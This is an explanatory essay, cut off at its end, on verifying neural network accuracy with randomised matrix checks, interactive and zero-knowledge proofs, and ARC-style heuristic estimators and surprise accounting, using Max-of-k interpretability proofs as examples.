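A checker can keep the theorem of Gross and colleagues unchanged and use random numbers only to check the arithmetic in the proof. The small chance of accepting a false bound is then the same no matter who chose the weights. Random testing, by contrast, draws the network's inputs at random, so its result depends on where the real inputs come from.

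Mahoney (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra*, describes this as using randomness as a computational resource on fixed data. He contrasts it with the statistical approach, which treats the data as random. The weights of a trained network are fixed data.

### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Much of the arithmetic in the Max-of-4 proofs consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the proof comes with a matrix C that is supposed to be the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Multiplying A and B again by the standard method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test:

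1. Choose a vector r of n random bits.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and accept if the two answers agree.

The test takes only 3n² multiplications because it never multiplies two matrices together. It always accepts a correct product but may miss an error in C. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which one row of AB − C is (1, −1) and the other is zero. The test misses the error with the vector (1, 1), because the two entries cancel, but finds it with (1, 0).

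If AB ≠ C, at least half of all choices of r give a nonzero result. AB − C then has a nonzero entry, which is multiplied by one bit of r. Whatever the other bits are, switching this bit from 0 to 1 changes the result for that row by exactly that entry, so the result can't be zero both times. Twenty independent trials therefore miss an error with probability less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, they take 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

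A single trial is enough if the entries of r come from a larger range. With q possible values per entry, the same argument gives an error probability of at most 1/q. *Maverick* (2026) states this for finite fields, which are number systems such as the remainders after division by a prime. It also notes that the test saves no time when B is a single vector, because checking then takes as long as multiplying.

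The guarantee has two conditions. First, the matrices must be final before the checker draws r, because someone who knew r could choose a wrong C that passes. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a fresh vector of bits drawn after the matrices are final misses an error at most half the time, even if everyone has seen the results of earlier trials. Second, the arithmetic must be exact, because a checker that rounds has to tolerate small differences, which could hide small errors.

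Chen's main result is that a checker that uses no randomness, may never err and receives only A, B and C needs essentially as many operations as multiplying the matrices by the best possible method. Chen assumes that this number grows as n^2.25, the rate in a proof that OpenAI released in November 2026. On that assumption, accepting a small chance of error saves a factor that grows at least as fast as n^0.25. The theorem doesn't cover a checker that also receives a hint, and the proofs of Gross and colleagues may contain such a hint.

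Freivalds' test could shorten multiplying out the copying table, the step that limits the shortest Max-of-4 proofs. The proof could include the finished table, and the checker would pass one random vector through the table and through the four matrices that produce it. That takes about 10,000 multiplications instead of 262,000. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, the reduction would be about a thousandfold. The accuracy bound would stay the same because the table is exact. These figures are calculated from the matrix sizes, not measured in experiments.

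### Estimating the leftover attention term

The proof needs only a bound on the size of the leftover attention term. The true size is below 1.85, but the deterministic bound that takes the least computation is 97 because it ignores cancellation.

Multiplying by random vectors can account for this cancellation. Call the product of the four matrices M, and let g be a vector of independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. Multiplying g by the matrices one at a time gives Mg without computing M. Each entry of Mg is a sum of entries of M multiplied by random numbers. When that sum is squared and averaged over g, the cross terms vanish, so the average squared length of Mg equals the sum of the squared entries of M. The square root of that sum is the Frobenius norm of M, which is about 12 and corresponds to the earlier bound of 17.

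The estimate might come out too low, so the checker has to add a safety margin. With s random vectors, the chance that the average squared length falls below a fraction x of its true value is at most

(x · e^(1−x))^(s/2),

whatever the matrix is. The table shows the bound that results for an error probability of one in a million, if the estimate comes out near 12.

| Random vectors | Safety factor | Bound on the leftover |
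|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 | 54 |
| 44 | 2 | 34 |
| 144 | 1.4 | 24 |

A bound of 34 equals about 5 steps between neighbouring numbers, compared with 14 for the bound of 97. By the same rough calculation as before, about 77% of sequences remain with a bound of 34, before any other losses, compared with only 40% with a bound of 97. This is a calculation from published figures, and nobody has used the method in a full proof for this model.

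The method saves no work on the Max-of-4 model. Each random vector takes 6,144 multiplications, one for every weight in the four matrices, so 44 vectors take slightly more work than multiplying the matrices out exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,096, 44 vectors would take about 1/600 of the work of exact multiplication.

That comparison makes the randomised method look better than it is, because the Frobenius norm can be computed exactly without multiplying everything out. If M = XYᵀ, the sum of its squared entries is the trace of (XᵀX)(YᵀY), where XᵀX and YᵀY each have only as many rows and columns as the model's width. Compared with this calculation, using 44 random vectors saves a factor of nearly 100 at a width of 4,096. Attention heads in language models are usually much narrower, often around 128, where the saving is only a factor of about 3. The method therefore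 needs a large width as well as a large vocabulary to save much work. A checker with enough compute for the exact calculation would do better to use the deterministic bound of 5.67, which takes a similar amount of work.

### How many random vectors are needed?

Liu and Qu (2026), in *Information Limits of Low-Rank Approximation Certification*, study a checker that judges a simplified version of a large matrix and can use the original only by multiplying it by vectors. The error is the share of the original's squared entries that the simplified version misses. The checker must reject if this share is at least ρ and accept if it is at most ρ − g, with at most a δ probability of error in either case.

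Distinguishing an error of 10% from one of 5%, with δ set to one in a million, takes about 800 vectors for a matrix of any size. When the gap g is small, halving it requires roughly four times as many vectors. Liu and Qu also proved that, as δ becomes very small, no procedure can use substantially fewer vectors in the worst case, even if it chooses each vector after seeing the earlier results. A checker that reads the weights directly may do better.

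The same batch of random vectors can check a whole series of simplifications, each extending the last, but the simplifications must be constructed independently of the batch. An automated search that kept adjusting its explanation of a network in response to the checker's results could end up fitting the random vectors, so it would need fresh ones to check its final answer.

Measuring the total size of noise with random vectors is easier than finding patterns within it. In *Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, Tropp and Webber (2023) took a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns and a strong pattern, and added noise of about 0.002 to each entry. The noise alone produced singular values of up to 0.4. The simplest randomised method, using 100 vectors, reconstructed an entry of 1.001 as 0.270. A method that multiplies by the matrix repeatedly gave 0.999. This difficulty matters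 more for finding a proof than for checking one, because someone has to find the patterns before the proof can subtract them.

### Sampling entries of the product

In their 2025 conversation, Filan suggested to Gross a simpler approach: computing only a random sample of the entries in the product of the four matrices, perhaps the square root of the total number. If the sampled entries are all small, the rest probably are too. Filan stressed that the randomness would come from the choice of entries, so the argument wouldn't depend on how training had set the weights.

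The checker can compute one entry without multiplying the middle two matrices in full, which Filan had wondered about. It passes a single row through the matrices in turn, which takes about 2,000 multiplications in the Max-of-4 model. However, a sample of entries can miss large ones. The product has 4,096 entries, so the checker would compute 64. If all 64 are small, the checker can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the entries are large, which still allows nearly 200 large entries. The norm estimate avoids this problem because every random vector involves all the entries at once.

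A few exceptions may be tolerable in a theorem about average accuracy, since each entry matters only for sequences that contain the corresponding pair of tokens. But a proof would have to establish how many sequences each exception could affect. The 64 entries on the diagonal, where a token attends to a copy of itself, are a particular problem because the last token always attends to itself as well as to the others, so every sequence involves at least one of them.

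Gross called the idea a great approach and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him. He had started with ordinary proofs because their theory is better established. He pointed out that several paths through a network share the same matrices, so one has to decide whether to share samples between paths. He added that one then has to combine the results into a statement about the output. He had not worked out the details but thought the most naive version might work.

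Checks can safely share samples if each gives a valid bound, because the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. Combining the results is a more serious problem. If the checker bounds two paths separately and adds the bounds, it again assumes that the worst cases coincide. Random sampling within each path doesn't fix that.

These methods also need a single fixed product to test, so they don't work once there are ReLU units between the matrices.

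### Letting a powerful prover do the work

Interactive proofs can handle non-linear computations. In an interactive proof, a prover with a lot of computing power answers random questions from a checker with very little. Many of these proofs use the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1990. It lets the checker verify a sum over exponentially many inputs with only one evaluation of the function being summed.

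*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) explains the protocol step by step. The function must be a polynomial, and all calculations take place in a large finite field. For example, if g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3, the prover might claim that the values of g at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 17.

1. The prover adds up g over y only and sends the result, 5x + 6. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 6 and 11, add up to 17.
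2. The checker picks a random x, say 4. The polynomial gives 26 there, so the prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends g(4, y) = 4y + 11. The checker confirms that 11 + 15 = 26 and picks a random y, say 7, where the polynomial gives 39.
4. The checker computes g(4, 7) itself and gets 39, so it accepts.

If the prover claims 18 instead, it has to send a false polynomial in the first step, such as 6x + 6. This agrees with the true one only at x = 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and so on until the checker computes the last value itself. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points. The chance of accepting a false sum is therefore at most the number of rounds times d, divided by the size of the field. With 24 rounds, a degree of 10 and a field of about 2⁶¹ numbers, that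 is about one in 10¹⁶.

An input to the Max-of-4 model consists of 24 bits, so the checker could in principle verify the model's exact accuracy in 24 rounds instead of running the model 16.8 million times. Someone would first have to express the model's success or failure as a suitable polynomial, which is awkward because softmax and the choice of the largest logit are not polynomials. The prover would still have to do at least as much work as the brute-force proof requires. For twenty numbers, the checker would need only 120 rounds, but the prover would have 2¹²⁰ sequences, too many to process.

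A claim about a single run of a network is much easier to prove. The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, applies sum-check one layer at a time. It turns a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which the checker knows. *SafetyNets* (2017) applied this to neural networks running on an untrusted cloud server. It worked only for networks built entirely from additions and multiplications, which excludes those using the usual ReLU.

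### Proofs about secret weights

Later systems support the usual non-linear functions, often by looking up their values in a table, and most also keep the weights secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, a company first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves a statement about those weights to an auditor. The guarantee usually depends on a cryptographic assumption as well as on random numbers, because it holds only against a prover with limited computing power.

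Some of these statements resemble the theorem of Gross and colleagues. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a language model reaches a claimed score on a given list of texts, without the auditor having to run the model. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) proves that a small model's prediction error is below a threshold. On handwritten digits, proving this takes about half a second and checking it takes about a third of a second. But Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certified score on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to performance on fresh data if the developer knew the test set in advance.

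Larger models take much longer. *ZKTorch* (2025) needs 1,398 seconds to prove that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, ran correctly, and 63 seconds to check the proof. GPT-J performs roughly 12 billion operations per token, which a modern graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second. An auditor with access to the weights could therefore rerun the model on a short text faster than they could check the proof.

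*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a zero-knowledge proof of a worst-case guarantee that no small change to a given input alters a secret network's answer. The system uses linear bound propagation, but it searches for good linear bounds outside the proof, which only has to establish that the chosen bounds are valid. For a network with 2.9 million weights, proving takes 5 minutes and checking takes 10 seconds. The bounds cover every input in the region around the given one, but the proof that they were computed correctly has a tiny chance of error. The bounds are as loose as they would be without the cryptography.

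### Short checks without understanding

Gross told Filan that finding a reasonably short proof is in some sense "understanding-complete", meaning nobody can do it without understanding the network. The Max-of-4 results support this for ordinary proofs, but interactive proofs are an exception. A prover that has run the model on every sequence can convince a checker of its exact accuracy without knowing that the model attends to the largest number. The prover's messages are polynomials that depend on the checker's random choices, and they don't explain the mechanism. A zero-knowledge proof goes further, since by definition it reveals nothing about why the statement is true.

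Interactive proofs are a problem for using proof length as a target for automated interpretability. If the target counted only the checker's work, a system could meet it by running the network on every input without explaining how it works. One remedy would be to count the prover's work as well. Another would be to allow randomness only in particular steps, such as checking a matrix product or estimating a norm, so that a short proof would still need to base its overall structure on an explanation of the network.

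The two approaches can also work together. The computation C in a proof by Gross and colleagues is an ordinary program, so a prover could run it and use an interactive proof to show that it returned the claimed bound. For the model with twenty inputs, understanding the model would reduce the prover's work from an impossible amount to about two minutes, and the randomness in the interactive proof could then shorten the check. The bound would still be 88.4%, because an interactive proof verifies the result of C without tightening it.

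## What if the unexplained parts are assumed to be independent?

All the guarantees so far give a bound, even if some can fail with a small, known probability. At the end of their paper, Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the bound. They would replace the pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values, with "typical-case heuristic guarantees". This means assuming that the unexplained parts are independent and working out what they would then typically add up to. The result is a heuristic estimate, a best guess that a later discovery may overturn.

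The idea comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, written at ARC. Suppose we know the averages of two quantities, X and Y, but nothing about how they are related. The presumption of independence is the default guess

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y],

which stands until somebody points out a connection between the two.

In the earlier example, each of 10,000 small terms equals 0.001 or −0.001. If we don't know the signs, our best guess is 0 for each term and for the total. To estimate how far the total is likely to be from 0, we square it. This gives 10,000 squares, which add up to 0.01 whatever the signs are, plus the product of every term with every other term. Under the presumption of independence, our best guess for each of these products is 0 × 0 = 0. We therefore estimate that the squared total is about 0.01 and the total about 0.1 in size, compared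 with a worst-case bound of 10. The estimate and the bound both use only the size of the terms, so the estimate takes no more computation than the bound.

Now suppose someone notices that the terms come in 5,000 pairs with equal signs. The products within pairs add another 0.01 to the squared total, which raises the estimated size from 0.1 to 0.14. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

### A habit from number theory

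Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about questions they could not settle. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes below N. We can improve this estimate by noting that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, and the corrected formula appears to agree with actual counts.

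The same reasoning can fail completely. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts just as many pairs of primes, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

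Less obvious connections can have the same effect. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts a solution with probability 1, and about three solutions with numbers up to a million, but none exists. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, so the chances of finding solutions of different sizes are not independent. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

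Christiano and colleagues sampled problems from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal rule for telling a good argument from a spurious one.

### From a habit to an algorithm

A heuristic estimator would supply such a rule. It is a program, so far mostly hypothetical, that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and estimates the quantity from those arguments. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120.

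With no further information, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that calculates the sixth digit of √101, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. Calculating the sixth digit of √102, which is 4, brings it back to 90. Once the estimator has all 20 digits, it outputs the true sum, 78.

Like a heuristic estimator, a proof checker receives a statement and an argument and doesn't have to find the argument itself. But a checker only accepts or rejects, so it gives no partial result for half of a proof, whereas an estimator always outputs a number and updates it as arguments arrive. One valid proof also settles a question permanently, while an estimator has to combine arguments that push its estimate in different directions.

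Proofs still count as arguments, so if an estimator receives a proof that a quantity lies between two limits, its estimate should lie between them too. For example, given the cubic proof for a Max-of-4 model, it would have to estimate the model's accuracy to be at least the lower bound that the proof establishes.

The simplest estimator for a circuit of logic gates treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu try this on a small circuit with three true-or-false inputs, where the last gate outputs TRUE if two intermediate results differ. Each intermediate result is TRUE with probability 3/8. If they were independent, they would differ with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But they share an input and tend to agree, so the circuit outputs TRUE for only 25% of inputs. A better estimator could accept advice about which pairs of gates to track, and then account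 for how those pairs vary together.

### An estimate for the Max-of-k model

Gabriel Wu tried the approach in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), on a model with the same design as the running example. Wu's model takes ten different numbers from a range of 64, so there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Wu estimated its soft accuracy, which is the average probability the model assigns to the right answer.

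The program makes a separate estimate for each of the 64 possible values of the largest number. For each estimate, it follows the model's steps using distributions instead of single values. It stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution.

1. It calculates how the attention scores are distributed. Apart from the rounding into tenths, this step is exact.
2. It converts scores into attention weights. For this it treats the scores of the ten positions as independent, although the ten numbers must all differ and each position occurs only once.
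3. It estimates each logit by multiplying attention weights by the effects of the tokens and adding up the results. It treats a token's attention weight and its effect on the logit as independent, although both depend on the same token.
4. It treats the 64 logits as independent and works out the probability of the right answer.

The estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. For Gross and colleagues' models with ten numbers, the cubic proof guarantees 91.4% accuracy on average, although their accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.9%. The comparison is rough because the two studies define accuracy and choose inputs differently, but those differences can't explain a gap of eight points. Most of the gap comes from bounding the errors instead of approximating them.

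Wu's program ran in about three seconds. If n is the size of the vocabulary, k the number of inputs and b the number of values stored per distribution, its running time grows as

n³ + n² · log k · b² · log b.

The number of steps in the estimate depends on the input length only through its logarithm, whereas the number of operations in the cubic proof grows with the square of the length. With Wu's settings, the formula for the estimate gives a few million steps before constant factors. The cubic proof for ten numbers takes about 270 million operations and the sub-cubic proof about 8 million, so the estimate probably takes about as much computation as a sub-cubic proof that establishes only 67%.

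An estimate near 100% for a nearly perfect model is a weak test, so Wu also added random noise to every weight, which made the model worse by varying amounts, and compared the estimates for 100 such models with their actual accuracy. The estimates were too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Storing more values per distribution consistently lowered the estimates, probably because averaging hides rare extreme cases. Step 3 may also inflate the estimates, because it treats attention and effect as unrelated. The second-largest number, which is the most likely wrong answer, gets more attention than the smaller ones and also raises its own logit.

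A proved lower bound can only be too low, which is the safe direction for an error. Wu's estimates were too high, so someone who relied on them would have thought the damaged models were better than they were.

Random testing again gives the better accuracy figure. Wu used it to measure the noised models' true accuracy, running each on 10,000 random inputs, which typically gives an error of half a percentage point or less. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that sampling is often more convincing than a heuristic argument, because it can't leave out a key consideration. They still want an alternative because a sample doesn't show *why* a circuit behaves as it does. Sampling works equally well on a cryptographically scrambled program, whereas a deduction from the program's structure has to identify the part that produces the behaviour.

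### Trying the presumption on the leftover attention term

Wu's program multiplies out the model's weight matrices in full before estimating anything, so it doesn't test the leftover attention term of the Max-of-4 model, which caused the most trouble for short proofs. The bound on that term was 2,732 when it used only the Frobenius norms of the four leftover matrices. The published figures are enough to calculate what the presumption of independence would give instead.

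When we multiply two of these matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of 32 terms, so its square contains 32 squares plus cross terms. We assume the cross terms are zero and the sizes of the entries in the two matrices are unrelated. The squared norm of the product is then the product of the two squared norms, divided by 32. Multiplying four matrices takes three such steps, so the worst-case figure of 2,732 shrinks by a factor of √(32³), or about 181, to 15. The exact figure is 17, but calculating it requires multiplying the matrices out, while the estimate only requires squaring and adding up the 6,144 leftover entries.

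The estimate is worse for the quantity that a proof needs, the largest difference within a row of the leftover table. If the entries were independent draws from a bell curve of the estimated width, the largest difference would be roughly 1.1, but the true value is 1.85. This fits what Gross told Filan, that the leftovers look roughly random but contain "a little bit of structure". The max row-diff bound that takes the least compute is 97, which is more than 50 times the true value but guaranteed to hold. The estimate of 1.1 is far closer, but it is too low, and the error can't be detected from the calculation itself.

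### Counting surprises

Heuristic estimates don't come with a proved bound, so we need another way to judge the explanations behind them. ARC proposes "surprise accounting", which measures explanations in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a coin flip carries one bit. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we accept it.

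ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which have 256 possible combinations. The inputs feed into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
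| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, which makes one bit for each of the 256 combinations.

Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

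The NOT gates show a pattern when we compare the two halves position by position. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT, so the paired signals are always opposite. In later layers, the NOTs match. If we still treat the choice between AND and OR as random, about half of this opposition disappears at each layer, so the correlation between the halves goes from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The last gate then outputs TRUE 78.1% of the time instead of 75%. There are 15 pairs of positions, and the NOTs in each could have either matched or differed, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08.

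The remaining pattern is that every AND in one half is paired with an OR in the other. This adds another seven bits, one per pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, and one of them is always TRUE. This explanation leaves no surprise and is a proof. The two earlier explanations are not proofs, but surprise accounting can score them on the same scale.

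ARC likens the bits in the explanation to proof length and the bits still unexplained to bound tightness. Gross and colleagues have to report length and tightness separately, because they measure length in operations and tightness in percentage points of accuracy, and nobody can say how to convert one into the other. ARC's two quantities are both in bits, so they can be added.

This changes how brute force, the tightest of all proofs, is judged. Christiano, Neyman and Xu discuss a proof that runs a circuit on every input. Each step works out for no apparent reason, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it was meant to explain. For ARC's circuit, the 256 bits of surprise would move from the fact to the proof, and the total would stay the same. The same applies to a list of memorised answers, which counts as a good explanation of a network only if no other explanation has a lower total.

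To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. ARC built the example by choosing one half at random, negating a copy of it and joining the two with an OR gate, so no further pattern should remain, barring a fluke. For a trained network, Wu takes the limit to be roughly the number of parameters. He had not done the accounting for his own estimate but strongly suspected that it was over this limit, so a close estimate can apparently still be a poor explanation by this measure.

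ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by adjusting their free parameters to reduce the total, much as training adjusts a network's weights. But on the circuit, a search that kept only clear improvements would have stopped too early, because noticing the NOT gates reduces the total by only 0.08 bits, even though it prepares for the step that removes 84 bits.

### How an estimate can mislead

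Even an estimated accuracy of 99.992% does not rule out a true accuracy of 50%, because the network could contain a connection that nobody has pointed out. ARC responds that a sufficiently thorough search for structure can make a conclusion robust without ruling out every possibility. This is somewhat persuasive in number theory, where mathematicians have searched the primes for patterns for centuries, but a newly trained network has had no such scrutiny. Its weights also come from an optimisation process that creates connections wherever they reduce the loss, so independence is a less natural default for networks than for primes. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation in parallel with training, so that the explanation can take account of how the weights came about.

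Even a good estimate of an average can be badly wrong about exceptions. Christiano, Neyman and Xu imagine 15 balls on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Treating the balls as independent makes the calculation easy, even for 10²⁰ gas molecules. It correctly shows that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half. In this estimate, the small remaining bias to the left shrinks exponentially with time. But if all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down, they never collide and they stay on the left. The probability of such a start shrinks much more slowly, so after a long time it accounts for most of the real bias, and the estimated bias is far too small.

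Selectively chosen arguments are a different danger, because a valid heuristic argument, unlike a valid proof, can take us further from the truth. In the example of 10,000 small terms, suppose that half are positive and someone reveals only those. Every revealed value is correct, but the estimate rises from 0 to 5 even though the true total is 0.

Letting two opponents argue does not solve this. Christiano, Neyman and Xu show why with an infinite sum, but a finite example also works. Suppose that 300 terms equal 2 and 600 terms equal −1, so the total is 0. In each round, one side reveals a 2 and the other reveals a −1, so the estimate rises by 1. It reaches 300 when the first side runs out of terms, and returns to 0 only after the other side reveals its remaining 300 terms, which means calculating the whole sum.

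Christiano and his co-authors reply that an estimate is a reasonable belief only if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Otherwise we also have to consider who chose them and why, which a heuristic estimator cannot do. They add that the problem seems confined to badly behaved quantities, such as sums in which large terms of opposite sign cancel. This is less reassuring for neural networks, because that kind of cancellation makes worst-case bounds loose. They acknowledge that if the problem were general, it would cast doubt on the entire project.

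### The search for a standard

For proof checkers there is an agreed standard: they should never accept a false statement, and they should accept every valid proof. Nobody has an equivalent for heuristic estimators. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good one should have:

- It outputs the right value for a constant.
- Its estimate for a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs.
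- Irrelevant arguments leave its estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering arguments also makes no difference.
- It presumes independence in the absence of evidence.

They knew of no estimator with all six.

Simple candidates, such as taking the midpoint of whatever bounds people have proved, fail on easy examples. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no statements, A and B. Exactly one of the four combinations (both true, only A, only B, neither) must hold, so their probabilities should add up to 1. But the only provable bounds on each probability are 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule gives each combination a probability of one half, for a total of 2.

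The presumption of independence can itself produce nonsense when it fills gaps in partial knowledge. Let X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, let X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and let Y and Z have the same. Nobody has calculated the correlation between X and Z, so we presume that it is 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

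although a square can't be negative. X and Z both follow Y closely, so they can't be unrelated to each other. Guessing a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives a sensible 0.42. Repairs of this kind work in simple cases, but Christiano and his co-authors had no efficient repair for the general case. Their own best candidate, cumulant propagation, suffers from this fault.

The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues adds another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. In the example of the square roots, the estimate is 90 before anyone has calculated a digit. If we ask the estimator what it will output after learning the digit for √101, the answer should also be 90, because the digit is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. In symbols, if Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a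 part of it, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′),

where G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments in Π. Probability theory has a corresponding law for averages, the law of iterated expectations. A stricter version also requires that none of the estimator's other estimates help to predict the error.

This requirement is hard to use as a test. A programmer could meet it by adding a special rule that recognises questions about the estimator's own output and returns the required answer, without improving any other estimate. The requirement also refers to the estimator's own code, so it gives little guidance to someone who hasn't written the estimator yet.

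The paper therefore tries an objective version. It draws quantities at random from a stated distribution and requires the errors to average zero and be uncorrelated with certain chosen predictors. This is an average-case guarantee over a distribution of estimation problems, not over a network's inputs.

Even this proved too demanding. One test problem was to estimate the average product of several random numbers that follow a joint bell curve with known covariances. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the numbers into pairs, which number 945 for ten numbers and about 655 million for twenty. Parts of this sum are natural predictors, and some are easy to compute. But finding the weights that combine a few of them into an accurate estimate is #P-hard, as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. The researchers conjecture that no other efficient way of combining them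 is accurate either. Approximate accuracy is achievable under certain assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open.

Another test problem was the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column. The weights are easy to find, but the resulting estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries. Multiplying the row-based and column-based estimates and dividing by a cruder one gives a formula that looks more sensible but fails the accuracy requirement. The researchers concluded that accuracy in this sense was the wrong standard and left open what the right one is.

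ARC has since worked more on particular kinds of network than on a universal standard. It judges estimates by the matching sampling principle, under which an estimate from the weights should be at least as accurate as one from random testing with the same amount of computation.

### Proving one part and estimating the rest

Gross told Filan about a compromise in which one proves what one can about the structured parts of a network and uses a heuristic or sampling argument only for the parts that look random. He stressed that this was his personal view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. ARC's estimator would treat a proof as one argument among others and return a single best guess, whereas Gross would keep the proof and use an estimate to fill the gap in it.

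For the main Max-of-4 model, the proof that accuracy is at least 63.5% relied on an error bound of 5.67 for the leftover attention term. Using a bound of 97, which takes less work to compute, lowered the result to 29.3%. Multiplying the heuristic estimate of 1.1 by five as a safety margin would give 5.5, and accuracy is at least 63.5% *if* the leftover term stays below 5.5. This conditional statement is a theorem, and the estimate is used only to support its premise. Checking everything takes about as much work as the proof that establishes 29.3%.

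The uncertainty is now confined to one named quantity, which others can examine separately, for instance with random vectors. The premise is true here, since the exact value is 1.85. But the factor of five doesn't come from the theory. A factor of 1.5 would also have looked reasonable, and it would have made the premise false.

Safety margins also compound in deeper networks. If the proof needs an estimate at each of ten layers and the errors multiply from one layer to the next, a fivefold margin at each layer inflates the final error estimate almost ten million times. The same compounding made the worst-case bounds useless. Avoiding it requires estimating the combined error of all ten layers at once.

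## When is an estimate without a worst-case bound known to be accurate?

The heuristic estimates for the noised ten-number models were about 2.5 percentage points too high, and we know this only from comparing them with random testing. If every estimate needs such a comparison, the method saves no work. To rely on the estimate alone, we need a reason to trust the method, such as a proof that its error is small on average over a stated family of networks.

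*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which multiply by a weight matrix, apply an activation function such as ReLU to every unit, and repeat. Every layer has n units. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common choice before training starts. The inputs are also independent and normally distributed. Given the particular weights drawn, the task is to estimate the average output over all inputs without running any through the network.

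### Cumulants

The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu had proposed in 2022. Cumulants are summary statistics that come in orders. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the means of its units, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two units X and Y,

E[XY] = κ(X) · κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

where κ stands for a cumulant. The product κ(X) · κ(Y) is the guess that the presumption of independence gives, and κ(X, Y), the covariance, corrects it.

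Higher-order cumulants capture dependencies among three or more units that don't show up in any pair. Let X and Y be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so someone who knows only the means and covariances would guess that XYZ averages 0. But XYZ is always 1, and the third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is also 1.

For a bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are zero. A unit in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so the distribution of its total is nearly a bell curve. Ignoring the higher-order cumulants therefore causes less error as the network gets wider.

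### One layer of the calculation

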